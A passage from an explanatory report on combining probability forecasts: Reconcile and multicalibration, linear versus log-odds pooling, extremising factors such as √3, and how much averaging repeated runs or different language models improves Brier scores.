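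Multicalibration doesn't always produce a single answer. The algorithm's forecasts for the four kinds of government were 0.39, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.06, but forecasts of 0.49, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.06 match the averages in all three groups just as well. Only the outcomes of the three governments with both features could show whether 0.39 or 0.49 is better, and three is far too few. As Roth and colleagues note, the statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1985 that if two forecasters are both calibrated on every subset that a computer could pick out of an endless series, they must eventually agree, though they can still disagree on any finite part of it.

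### The Reconcile procedure

Roth and colleagues use the disagreement itself to decide which group to check. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models and a set of cases with known outcomes. The user sets how large a difference counts as a dispute (ε) and what share of disputed cases is acceptable (α). Reconcile then works as follows:

1. Find the cases on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of all cases, stop.
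2. Split them into the cases where one model is higher and the cases where the other is.
3. In each part, compare each model's average forecast with the observed frequency. This gives up to four gaps. Pick the one for which (share of cases) × (gap)² is largest.
4. Shift that model's forecasts in that part by the gap, and go back to step 1.

Suppose models X and Y have the same Brier score on the same 1,000 questions, all of which have since resolved. We count a difference of more than 0.1 between their forecasts as a dispute. On 200 questions, Y's forecast is about 0.20 higher than X's, and on the other 800 they agree. On the disputed questions, X's forecasts average 0.30 and Y's average 0.50, and 84 of the 200 events happened, a frequency of 0.42.

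X is off by 0.12 and Y by 0.08, so Reconcile adds 0.12 to each of X's disputed forecasts. This lowers X's mean squared error on those questions by 0.12² = 0.0144. If X had forecast 0.30 for all of them, its Brier score there would fall from 0.2580 to 0.2436. Over all 1,000 questions the score falls by only 0.0029, because the other 800 forecasts stay the same. The models are now about 0.08 apart on the disputed questions, so Reconcile stops. With ε set to 0.05, it would run another round and lower Y's forecasts by 0.08.

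Averaging the two models would have given 0.40, which is almost as good here. But if 60% of the disputed events had happened, the average would still be 0.40, while Reconcile would have moved X to 0.60. Reconcile can go outside the range of the two forecasts because it uses the outcomes.

The proof that it stops is much like the one for multicalibration. While at least a share α of the cases is in dispute, one of the two parts contains at least α/2 of all cases. The models' averages there are more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses the observed frequency by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure rounds its shifts, which can cost half of this gain. If the models start with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, then

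number of rounds ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²)

The theorem also guarantees that neither model gets less accurate, and that the two end up disagreeing about less than a fraction α of cases. So if two equally accurate models disagree about many cases, they can't both be the best available, because their disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them.

These guarantees hold exactly for the data that Reconcile uses. Extending them to new cases requires data that neither model was trained on, drawn independently from the same population as the new cases. The number of cases required is on the order of 1/(α³ε²), which is 100,000 when α and ε are both 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By comparison, estimating an outcome's frequency to within 0.1 in a single group that makes up 10% of cases takes on the order of 1,000 cases. The number of cases Reconcile needs doesn't depend on how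 complicated the models are.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues made the first implementation in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) and ran it 4,517 times on standard datasets about income, credit, crime and commuting. They counted two predictions as disagreeing if they differed by more than 0.2. Every run ended within 7 rounds, while the theorem's limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement on cases held back for testing fell to zero in nearly all runs, and accuracy generally improved.

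They also combined many models by reconciling two, keeping one of the results, reconciling that with the next model, and so on. This did better than a majority vote, and it held up well when they replaced some of the models with random guessers. But a majority vote discards the probabilities, so it is a weak baseline on the Brier score. On the one dataset where they averaged the forecasts instead, averaging was clearly more accurate than Reconcile. Accuracy also depended on the order of the models. On the income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. These results don't give a forecaster with several models a reason to prefer Reconcile to a good average.

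### When agreement isn't enough

Two models can agree and both be wrong. Reconcile never changes a forecast on which the models agreed from the start, so in the example it would not correct any error that X and Y share on the other 800 questions. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors. Multicalibration can catch some of these errors, but only in groups that someone chose to include.

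Small groups are also a problem, because reconciled models can still disagree about them. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in the 1% of people on whom two such models disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help him, and the researchers admit they can say nothing about his true probability. But since few people are in his position, they suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or giving the person the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable forecast.

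Even a small difference between two forecasts can matter if they fall on either side of a threshold. If a doctor treats patients whose probability of illness is above 0.5, forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions. This is fairly harmless when both forecasts are close to the true probability, because treating is then nearly as good in expectation as not treating. More seriously, a correction that improves the Brier score can make decisions worse.

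Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with an example. Suppose half of all patients have a rash and are healthy, and the other half have no rash and are ill. Model X gives patients with a rash a 0.4 probability of being ill and the others 0.2. Model Y gives them 0.6 and 0.4. X averages 0.30, Y averages 0.50, and half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile adds 0.20 to all of X's forecasts, which makes X identical to Y. X's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36. But before the update, a doctor who relied on X treated nobody, which was wrong for half of the patients. After it, the doctor treats only the healthy patients, which is wrong for all of them.

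The example is extreme, since both models rank the patients backwards and a constant forecast of 0.5 would beat either one, but it shows that the theorem does not prevent bad decisions. Du and colleagues propose a different procedure, ReDCal, which finds the cases where the two models' forecasts lead to different actions. It corrects one model's average forecast on those cases, then groups them by the action that the corrected forecasts lead to and fixes any gap that remains. In tests on photographs of everyday objects and of skin lesions, ReDCal lowered the Brier score less than Reconcile did but reduced the losses from bad decisions more. The user has to specify the possible actions and the loss from each in advance.

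### One-off geopolitical questions

A question about whether a particular government will fall has few close precedents, but the forecaster can still use part of this approach, because Reconcile groups cases by their forecasts rather than by subject. An AI forecaster with two models can collect resolved questions on any political topic where model X's forecast was well below model Y's, and see how often those events happened. If they happened 42% of the time, that is evidence about the next question where the models disagree in the same way, even if no earlier question involved a minority government.

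An AI forecaster will rarely have enough data to rely on the theorem, though. The questions must have resolved after both models were trained, or the answers may be in their training data. Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison covered only 99 questions. If two models disagreed about a fifth of those, that would leave about 20. If 8 of those 20 events happened, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.2 to 0.6, which includes both 0.30 and 0.50.

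With so few cases, it makes more sense to shift the forecasts only part of the way toward the observed frequency. The forecaster could use shrinkage, as it did for base rates, starting from the average of the two models. Suppose that average is 0.40 and the forecaster gives it the weight of 20 cases. If 12 of the 20 disputed events happened, the new estimate is (0.40 × 20 + 12)/(20 + 20) = 0.50, halfway between the average and the observed 0.60.

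Political outcomes also aren't independent draws from a stable population. One financial crisis can bring down several governments, so ten resolved questions may hold little more information than one. Coalition habits change, and developers replace their models every few months, so last year's record of how two models disagreed may not apply to their successors. Roth and colleagues' advice about Kasey seems more useful here than the theorem. A large disagreement between models is a good reason to run more searches on that question or have a person examine it.

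Researchers have begun to use multicalibration with language models. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, cites work on multicalibrated confidence scores, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) is a more recent example. Confidence in an answer is easier to calibrate than a geopolitical forecast, because researchers can often check thousands of answers at once against a key. For event forecasts, *CHAIN* (2026) corrects language models with a graph of causes and their timing. It reports better calibration and accuracy on eight datasets than the methods it was compared with. The tests of Reconcile by Behzad and colleagues and by Du and colleagues used tables and images, so they don't show whether it would help language models that forecast events.

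## Should estimates be averaged as probabilities or as log odds?

A forecaster with few resolved questions can't learn much from how its models disagreed in the past, so it usually has to average their forecasts, which it can do in more than one way. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.50. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 0.255. The log-odds pool averages the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability of 0.091.

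For estimates p₁, …, pₖ with weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1, the formulas are

linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ

log-odds pool: ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₖ ln(pₖ/(1 − pₖ))

With equal weights, the log-odds pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1/99 and 1, so their geometric mean is √(1/99) ≈ 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005 ≈ 0.091. A third option is the median, which is the middle estimate or, by convention, the average of the two middle estimates when there is an even number of estimates.

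The table compares all three on the opening example's five runs about the minority government, and on a variant in which the lowest estimate is 0.001.

| Estimates | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.091 | 0.255 |
| 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| 0.001, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.206 | 0.094 | 0.200 |

Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give almost the same result for the original five runs. The results differ a lot once one run gives an extreme estimate, because 0.12 and 0.001 are close together as probabilities but far apart as log odds. If a single estimate is exactly zero, averaging log odds gives a combined probability of zero, whatever the other estimates are.

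### Merging outcomes and updating on evidence

The linear pool gives consistent answers when outcomes are merged or split. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, shows that the log-odds pool may not. Suppose exactly one of three parties, A, B or C, will lead the next government. Each of three models gives a different party 50% and the other two 25% each. The linear pool gives every party a third. The log-odds pool, applied to one party at a time, gives each of them 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5%. It also gives "A or B" 67.5%, although its separate probabilities for A and B add up to 65%.

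A commenter on the post suggested rescaling the three numbers so they add up to 1. The author replied that the forecast for A would then depend on which other questions someone had asked. It would be 32.5% if the models had forecast only A, and 33.3% if they had also forecast B and C, even though nobody had learned anything new about A.

The log-odds pool has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether the forecaster pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both models agree that the new evidence is four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Each model multiplies its odds by 4, which also multiplies the pooled odds by 4.

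| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool of 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.578 | 0.419 |
| Log-odds pool of 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

Averaging log odds gives the same result whether you update on new evidence before or after averaging. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, for example, adds ln 4 to every model's log odds and therefore to their average. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

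Consistency with Bayesian updating is less of an advantage for log odds averaging than it looks, because the linear pool is also consistent if the forecaster updates the models' weights. Evidence about the event is also evidence about the models. Suppose the new evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance otherwise. The evidence then had a probability of 0.206 under the model with a forecast of 0.01, and 0.50 under the model with a forecast of 0.50. A forecaster who weighted the models equally beforehand should now give the second a weight of 0.71. With the new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 0.578, the same as if the forecaster had averaged the original forecasts and then updated the average.

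No rule with fixed weights has all of these properties unless it copies a single forecaster. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a 1980 proof by Aczél and Wagner that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools meet two modest conditions. If all the forecasters agree, the pool must agree with them, and the pooled probability of an event must depend only on their probabilities for that event. But a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same answer whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating only if one forecaster has all the weight. Genest and Zidek reviewed impossibility results of this kind in 1986.

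### Why the estimates differ

No pooling rule has every desirable property, so the choice must depend on why the estimates differ. Averaging the probabilities, known as the linear pool, is right if one model's estimate reflects all the relevant information, the others add nothing, and the forecaster has no idea which model is the fully informed one. If each of two models has a 50% chance of being the fully informed one, the probability of the event is the average of their two estimates.

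The log-odds pool can do better when some forecasters know everything that others know and more. A commenter on the same post simulated calibrated forecasters who all start at 0.5 and follow one developing story, each stopping at a random time without knowing how late it is. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. If one forecaster says 0.5 and another says 0.9, the second has probably followed the story for longer, so the best answer is likely to be closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.70 and the log-odds pool gives 0.75. In the simulation, the log-odds pool was more accurate over a wide range of settings.

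The choice matters most when some estimates are extreme. The linear pool of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the lower estimate is one in a trillion. If the second forecaster had good reasons for such a tiny number, the linear pool loses most of that information. The same change moves the log-odds pool from about 1% to about one in three million. But one unreliable source can therefore move the log-odds pool arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, whereas one of ten equally weighted sources can't move the linear pool by more than 10 percentage points.

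Two examples from the discussion under the post show that you can't choose the better method from the estimates alone. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket look like an excellent buy, while the log-odds pool is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people see a long sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both examples, but in the second the linear pool is much closer to the truth.

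*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* also connects the choice of average to the choice of score. Suppose the forecaster would otherwise pick one of the two models at random and submit its estimate, 0.01 or 0.50. The linear pool lowers the expected Brier score by 0.060 relative to that random choice, whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees a larger improvement. For the log score, the log-odds pool has the best guarantee, an improvement of 0.256 either way. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to use both the log score and the log-odds pool. These guarantees cover only the worst case, and either pool may be more accurate in practice on either score.

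### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts (a linear pool) is uncalibrated whenever it gives weight to forecasts that sometimes differ. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

Suppose half of all events in some class happen. Two models each forecast every event from their own evidence, assigning it a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. Both are calibrated, and their errors are independent given the outcome.

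| Forecasts | Share of questions | Linear pool | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0.7 | 29% | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.3 | 29% | 0.30 | 0.155 |

When both models estimate 0.7, the event happens 84.5% of the time, because each model has evidence that the other lacks. Averaging log odds gives the same three results here as averaging probabilities, so switching wouldn't help.

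The idea of the proof takes only a few lines. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. When a calibrated model says p₁, the outcomes average p₁, so over all questions the average of p₁y equals the average of p₁². The same holds for p₂. The average of my is therefore the average of (p₁² + p₂²)/2. But

m² = (p₁² + p₂²)/2 − (p₁ − p₂)²/4

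and subtracting gives

average of my − average of m² = average of (p₁ − p₂)²/4

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive unless the two models always agree, so m can't be calibrated if they ever differ. The positive sign means that the pool's forecasts, though right on average over all questions, tend to be too close to that average. Events with high forecasts tend to happen more often than predicted, and events with low forecasts less often.

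An uncalibrated pool can still score better than the individual models in it. In the example, each model has a Brier score of 0.21, and the pool has 0.193. Replacing the pool's answers with the observed frequencies would lower the score further, to 0.181.

The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the individual models are miscalibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging pulls their forecasts towards the middle, which may correct the overconfidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, credits Stephen Hora with showing this in 2004, both in theory and with data.

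Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing it through a curve that pushes it towards 0 or 1. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and the parameters α and β control its shape. With α = β = 1, the pool stays as it is. With α = β = 3, 0.70 becomes 0.84, 0.30 becomes 0.16 and 0.50 doesn't change. This adjustment nearly corrects the example. The forecaster has to fit the parameters to past outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of quantities.

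Pools of such forecasts also overstate uncertainty. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes a case in which three forecasters each give a whole distribution for an unknown number. The variance of the pooled distribution averages about 4.2, but the squared error of its mean averages only 2.8. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities reduces the variance to 3.5, which is still too high.

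### Extremising and shared evidence

Extremising a combined forecast means moving it further from its starting point. How far to move it depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

Suppose two models start from a prior of 0.5 and each arrives at 0.7. Each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the forecaster can multiply by 7/3 twice, which gives odds of 49/9, or a probability of 0.845. If both estimates rely on the same article, the evidence counts once and the answer is 0.7.

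For cases in between, let L₀ be the log odds of the starting probability and L the average log odds of the k forecasts. The combined log odds are

L₀ + d(L − L₀)

where d is the extremising factor. With d = 1 this is the ordinary log-odds pool, and with fully independent evidence d equals k. Suppose a share c of each forecaster's evidence, measured in log odds, is common to all of them, and the rest is independent. The common part should count once and the private parts should all be added up, so d = c + k(1 − c). Five runs that all say 0.7, starting from 0.5, would then justify the following forecasts:

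| Share of evidence in common | Factor d | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.93 |
| 0% | 5 | 0.99 |

When extremising, the starting point matters as much as the factor. If two models with independent evidence both estimate 25% after starting from 50%, the combined estimate is 10%. If they started from 10%, each model's evidence favours the event, and the combined estimate is 50%. Extremising away from 0.5 in the second case would lower the forecast when it should go up.

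Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, propose a way to estimate the starting point, the forecasters' shared prior, when it is unknown. They ask each forecaster for a probability and a guess at the average of everyone else's. A forecaster with no private evidence would give the shared prior in both answers. Suppose people who say 0.8 expect the others to average 0.74, and people who say 0.5 expect 0.62. On a straight line through these points, someone who said 0.7 would expect an average of 0.7, so 0.7 is the estimated prior. If the average forecast is 0.6, extremising should lower it, further from 0.7, although the usual method would raise it because 0.6 is above 0.5. In their experiments on general knowledge, sports and art prices, the method generally improved calibration compared with other methods that need no past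 data.

They tested people, but an AI forecaster often has a more direct way to find a starting point, such as using a base rate. This only works if the models started from that base rate. Otherwise, their forecasts don't show how far the evidence moved them from it.

### Which case do repeated runs resemble?

Estimates from repeated runs of one model are strongly correlated because the runs share training data and ways of reasoning, and often find the same news. If five runs read the same documents and all give 0.7, their agreement shows that the model reliably produces 0.7 from those documents, but it adds no evidence about the event.

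Runs can still find different evidence, as they did on Murphy's tournament question. Some of that evidence may have been independent, which would justify a factor somewhat above 1. Different models probably share less information than runs of one model do, but they are trained on much the same text and search the same web.

There is a case for averaging log odds without extremising when runs differ only through random variation in how the model reads the evidence. Suppose a model's estimates centre on 0.95 but vary by 1.5 in log odds in either direction, so one run gives 0.81 and another gives 0.99. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.90, because there is less room for error above 0.95 than below it. Averaging the log odds gives 0.95. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, list this compression of the probability scale as one of two reasons for extremising that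 Jonathan Baron and colleagues identified in 2014, the other being partly independent information. Averaging log odds corrects for the compression only if the variation is roughly symmetric in log odds.

Language models may need extremising for another reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, for example by saying 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. Each run has this fault, so the forecaster should correct it even when there is only one run, and more runs won't reveal it. The size of the correction has to come from the model's track record, whereas the factor d in the table above depends on shared evidence.

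An AI forecaster also doesn't have to guess how much its runs' information overlaps, because it can record what each run read. In the system that Alur and colleagues describe, a supervisor agent looks for disagreements in the reasoning of all the runs and searches again to resolve them. If one run found a relevant court ruling that the others missed, a new forecast that accounts for the ruling is better than any combination of the old probabilities.

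### The square root of 3

Neyman and Roughgarden look for a factor that works reasonably well when the forecaster doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. They imagine an adversary who picks what each expert knows to make the chosen rule perform as badly as possible. The experts start from the same prior and estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth. Each expert reports the number's expected value given their own evidence.

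Without further limits, the adversary always wins. Suppose a government falls if exactly one of two small parties changes sides, and each party is equally likely to change or stay. One expert knows what the first party will do and another knows what the second will do. Together they know the outcome, but each can only say 0.5, and no rule can recover the answer from those two estimates.

Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases with a condition called projective substitutes, which formalizes the idea that additional evidence has diminishing returns. For any two groups of experts, the first group predicts what the second would conclude from its own combined evidence. If both groups then learn what one more expert knows, the first group's prediction must not get worse on average.

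Their rule averages the experts' estimates and moves the average away from the prior:

combined estimate = prior + d × (average − prior)

For k experts they set

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

which is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and approaches √3 ≈ 1.73 as the number grows. In their opening example, growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average is 1.33%. The factor for three experts is 1.42, so the rule gives 3 − 1.42 × 1.67, or about 0.6%.

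Performance is measured by squared error. The benchmark is a forecaster who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The table shows how much of that forecaster's improvement over the prior each method is guaranteed to achieve.

| Experts | Pick one at random | Average | Extremised average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
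| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

For five experts, no rule that doesn't use the prior can guarantee more than 0.360, so most of the gain from extremising depends on knowing the experts' prior.

The factor is a compromise between two cases: the best factor is k if the experts' signals are independent and the quantity is their sum, and 1 if the experts all have the same signal. A forecaster who knows which case applies should use the factor for that case instead. For repeated runs that read the same sources, even 1.53 may be too high.

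Some forecasters have adopted the constant for yes/no questions by multiplying the average log odds by √3, which extremises the forecast away from 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this. It applies to probabilities because a yes/no event can be treated as a quantity that is either 0 or 1, whose expected value is its probability, but it doesn't carry over to log odds. In the example with two independent models, if one model gives 0.7, there is a 58% chance that the other agrees, which would take the combined forecast to 0.845, and a 42% chance that the combined forecast is 0.5. The expected final probability is 0.7, as the theorem requires, but the expected final log odds are 0.98, while the log odds of 0.7 are only 0.85. Neyman and Roughgarden say that other ways of extremising probabilities fall outside their setting.

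Starting from 0.5 also departs from the theorem, and for the minority government forecast this matters more than the choice of scale. The five runs average 0.23.

| Method | Starting point | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, d = 1.53 | 0.10 (Europe) | 0.30 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, d = 1.53 | 0.30 (the country) | 0.19 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, d = 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
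| Log odds multiplied by √3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Choosing a starting point therefore raises the same problem as choosing a reference class. When applied to probabilities, the rule can also give results below 0 or above 1. If all five runs gave 0.05 and the prior was 0.5, the result would be −0.19. Replacing negative results with zero keeps the guarantee for squared error, but makes the log score infinite if the event happens. This is a practical reason to prefer log odds, even though the theorem doesn't support using the constant on that scale.

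### Tail risks and overfitting

Extremising is most dangerous for rare events with large consequences. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns a pooled forecast of 2% into 0.12%. Someone deciding how much to pay to insure against a loss of 1 million would then estimate the expected loss at about 1,200 instead of 20,000. If 2% was right, this mistake adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, so a forecaster who chose the factor by Brier score might never notice it.

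Defenders of extremising can reply that much of this danger comes from starting at 0.5. If the event has a base rate of 1% and the models started from there, a forecast of 2% means they found evidence for it, and the same factor raises the forecast to 3.3%. Limiting how extreme the final answer can be, as Murphy's system does, also helps, but then the system can't express risks below that limit. When the stakes are high and the overlap is unknown, it seems safer to leave a small probability alone than to divide it by 17.

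A forecaster that fits the extremising factor to past results risks overfitting. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has said 0.7 on 50 unrelated questions. There is about a 14% chance that 39 or more of the events happened, and the factor that best fits such a record is 1.5 or higher. The forecaster would then extremise forecasts that needed no correction. More flexible rules can overfit in more ways. Peng and colleagues learn a separate weight for each model and don't require the weights to add up to 1. In their log-odds pool, weights that add up to more than 1 extremise away from 0.5, so the data determine both each model's relative weight and how far to extremise.

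The usual way to avoid overfitting the factor is to choose it on one set of questions and test it on later ones. A forecaster with a short record can also shrink the fitted factor towards 1. A factor from theory, such as Neyman and Roughgarden's, can't overfit because it uses no past outcomes, but it may not suit the particular forecasters. Even a well-tested factor can go out of date. If a developer trains a new model to hedge less, the old correction will make it overconfident.

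## How much does an AI gain by combining repeated runs and different models?

On the Brier score, even a plain average of several forecasts has a guaranteed advantage: it never does worse than the forecasts in it do on average. For forecasts p₁, …, pₙ with mean m, and an outcome y,

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The last term measures how far the forecasts spread around their mean. For the five runs about the minority government (0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40), it is 0.009. If the government survives, the mean of 0.23 scores 0.053, while the runs score 0.062 on average. If it falls, the scores are 0.593 and 0.602. The gain is 0.009 either way, because it depends only on the spread.

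The guarantee compares the mean with a run picked at random, so the best run can still beat the mean. This happened on the tournament question where Murphy's five runs diverged. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run worked out that the site uses fixed map images that someone has to edit by hand, and answered 0.28. The other four missed this, and the mean was 0.57. The answer was no, so the best run scored 0.08 and the mean scored 0.32. A randomly picked run would have scored about 0.36 on average.

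The identity isn't a reason to seek out forecasts that disagree. If the lowest run about the government had given 0.90 instead of 0.12, the spread would be much larger, but the mean would rise to 0.39 and score 0.149 if the government survived. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites forecasting data in which more spread went together with larger errors.

### Why correlated errors limit the gain

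Averaging helps most when the forecasts' errors are unrelated. Call a run's error the difference between its forecast and the best forecast that the available evidence would support. Suppose the errors average zero over many questions, each run's error has variance v, and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors then contains v once for each run, and rv once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean's error:

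v(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows how much of a single run's error variance remains after averaging.

| Correlation r | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

We can split each run's error into two parts. The shared part, with variance rv, is the same in every run, perhaps because all the runs read the same misleading article. The private part, with variance (1 − r)v, comes from chance differences in what each run finds and how it reasons. Averaging shrinks only the private part. With a correlation of r = 0.7, averaging ten runs leaves 73% of a single run's error variance, and adding more runs can't reduce it below 70%.

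Whatever the correlation, averaging two runs removes half of the private part's variance, averaging five removes 80% and averaging ten removes 90%. After that, a forecaster can gain much more only by reducing the shared part.

Averaging forecasts lowers the Brier score by a smaller percentage than it lowers the error variance, because even the best possible forecast of an uncertain event has an expected score above zero, and averaging can't reduce that minimum.

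### What repeated runs gained in tests

Alur and colleagues ran their system, the AIA Forecaster, ten times on each question in a set from ForecastBench, with separate searches for each run. The Brier score was 0.1182 for one randomly chosen run per question and 0.1140 for the mean of all ten. The choice of average hardly mattered, since the median scored 0.1138 and a mean that left out the highest and lowest runs scored 0.1142.

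Going from one run to ten improves the score by 0.0042, or about 4%. By the identity, this improvement should roughly equal the runs' average squared distance from their mean, so runs typically differed from their mean by 6 or 7 percentage points. We can also use the identity to estimate a score of 0.1145 for five runs and 0.1135 for an unlimited number, so ten runs already come within 0.0005 of the limit.

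A larger test showed the same pattern. Alur and colleagues took 50 runs on each of 1,610 prediction-market questions and drew samples of different sizes from them. The score fell sharply from one run to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

Murphy spent about $250 in total to run each of 400 questions five times, or about 12.5 cents per run. If his runs varied as much as the AIA Forecaster's, going from five runs to ten would cost about 60 cents more per question and lower the Brier score by 0.0005.

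Murphy also found that accuracy rose as he averaged more runs, up to the five he had. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities improved accuracy a little more. He tried pulling the combined forecast towards 0.5 when the runs disagreed, but the best setting in cross-validation was not to pull it at all.

Averaging helps less when the runs already agree. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the running summary of the evidence in Murphy's system reduced the typical standard deviation between runs on market questions from 0.094 to 0.030. Averaging could therefore lower the Brier score by roughly 0.009 without the summary but only 0.001 with it (the squares of those standard deviations). The summary also raised the Brier Index on market questions by 5.3 points. Murphy averaged five runs both with and without it, so the summary must have reduced errors that averaging had not removed. With GPT-5.4, the summary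 brought no clear gain.

### Can a supervisor beat the mean?

Averaging the forecasts ignores the reasoning behind them. A language model that reads all the runs, called a supervisor, could in principle notice that one of them rests on a mistake. Alur and colleagues tested three kinds of supervisor on the ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisor picks the best of ten answers | 0.1191 |
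| One run picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor reads the ten answers and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The supervisor that picked one answer did about as well as a random choice. Picking gives up the gain from averaging, so this supervisor would have had to choose runs that were 0.0042 better than random ones to match the mean. The supervisor that read the answers and gave its own forecast could average them, but its reasoning showed it gave too much weight to outliers.

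The best supervisor listed the points on which the runs disagreed, such as the right base rate, and searched for evidence on them. It then gave a new forecast with low, medium or high confidence. The system used the new forecast only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean.

Unlike the supervisor that only read the answers, this one could search, and it left the mean alone when it was unsure. The second difference may explain part of its success. Its advantage over the mean is small, at 0.0015. When Alur and colleagues compared the supervisors, they gave the score without any aggregation as 0.1199, but a single run had scored 0.1182 in their test of simple averages. That difference of 0.0017 between two baselines is a reason not to rely on a gain of 0.0015, even though a mean of ten runs varies less than a single run.

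Murphy tried a supervisor modelled on this one, also with its own searches, and it did worse than the plain mean on ForecastBench, though he calls the result preliminary and gives no numbers. Several differences between the systems could explain this. His supervisor saw each run's reasoning but not its probability, so it had to guess from the text the probabilities that the mean uses directly. Murphy also doesn't mention a rule for keeping the mean when the supervisor was unsure, and without one, every bad revision would affect the final forecast. And if his runs mostly agreed, as they did on market questions when the model kept a summary, there were fewer disagreements for another search to resolve.

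It seems sensible to use the mean by default and let a supervisor replace it only when a search turns up something specific. The WorldAtlas question would have been a good candidate, because only one run had noticed how the site makes its maps, and a supervisor could have checked this with a search.

### Mixing different models

Different models should share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between runs of the same model and 0.6 between runs of different models. Averaging ten runs of one model leaves 91% of a single run's error variance. Averaging two runs from each of five equally accurate models leaves 67%.

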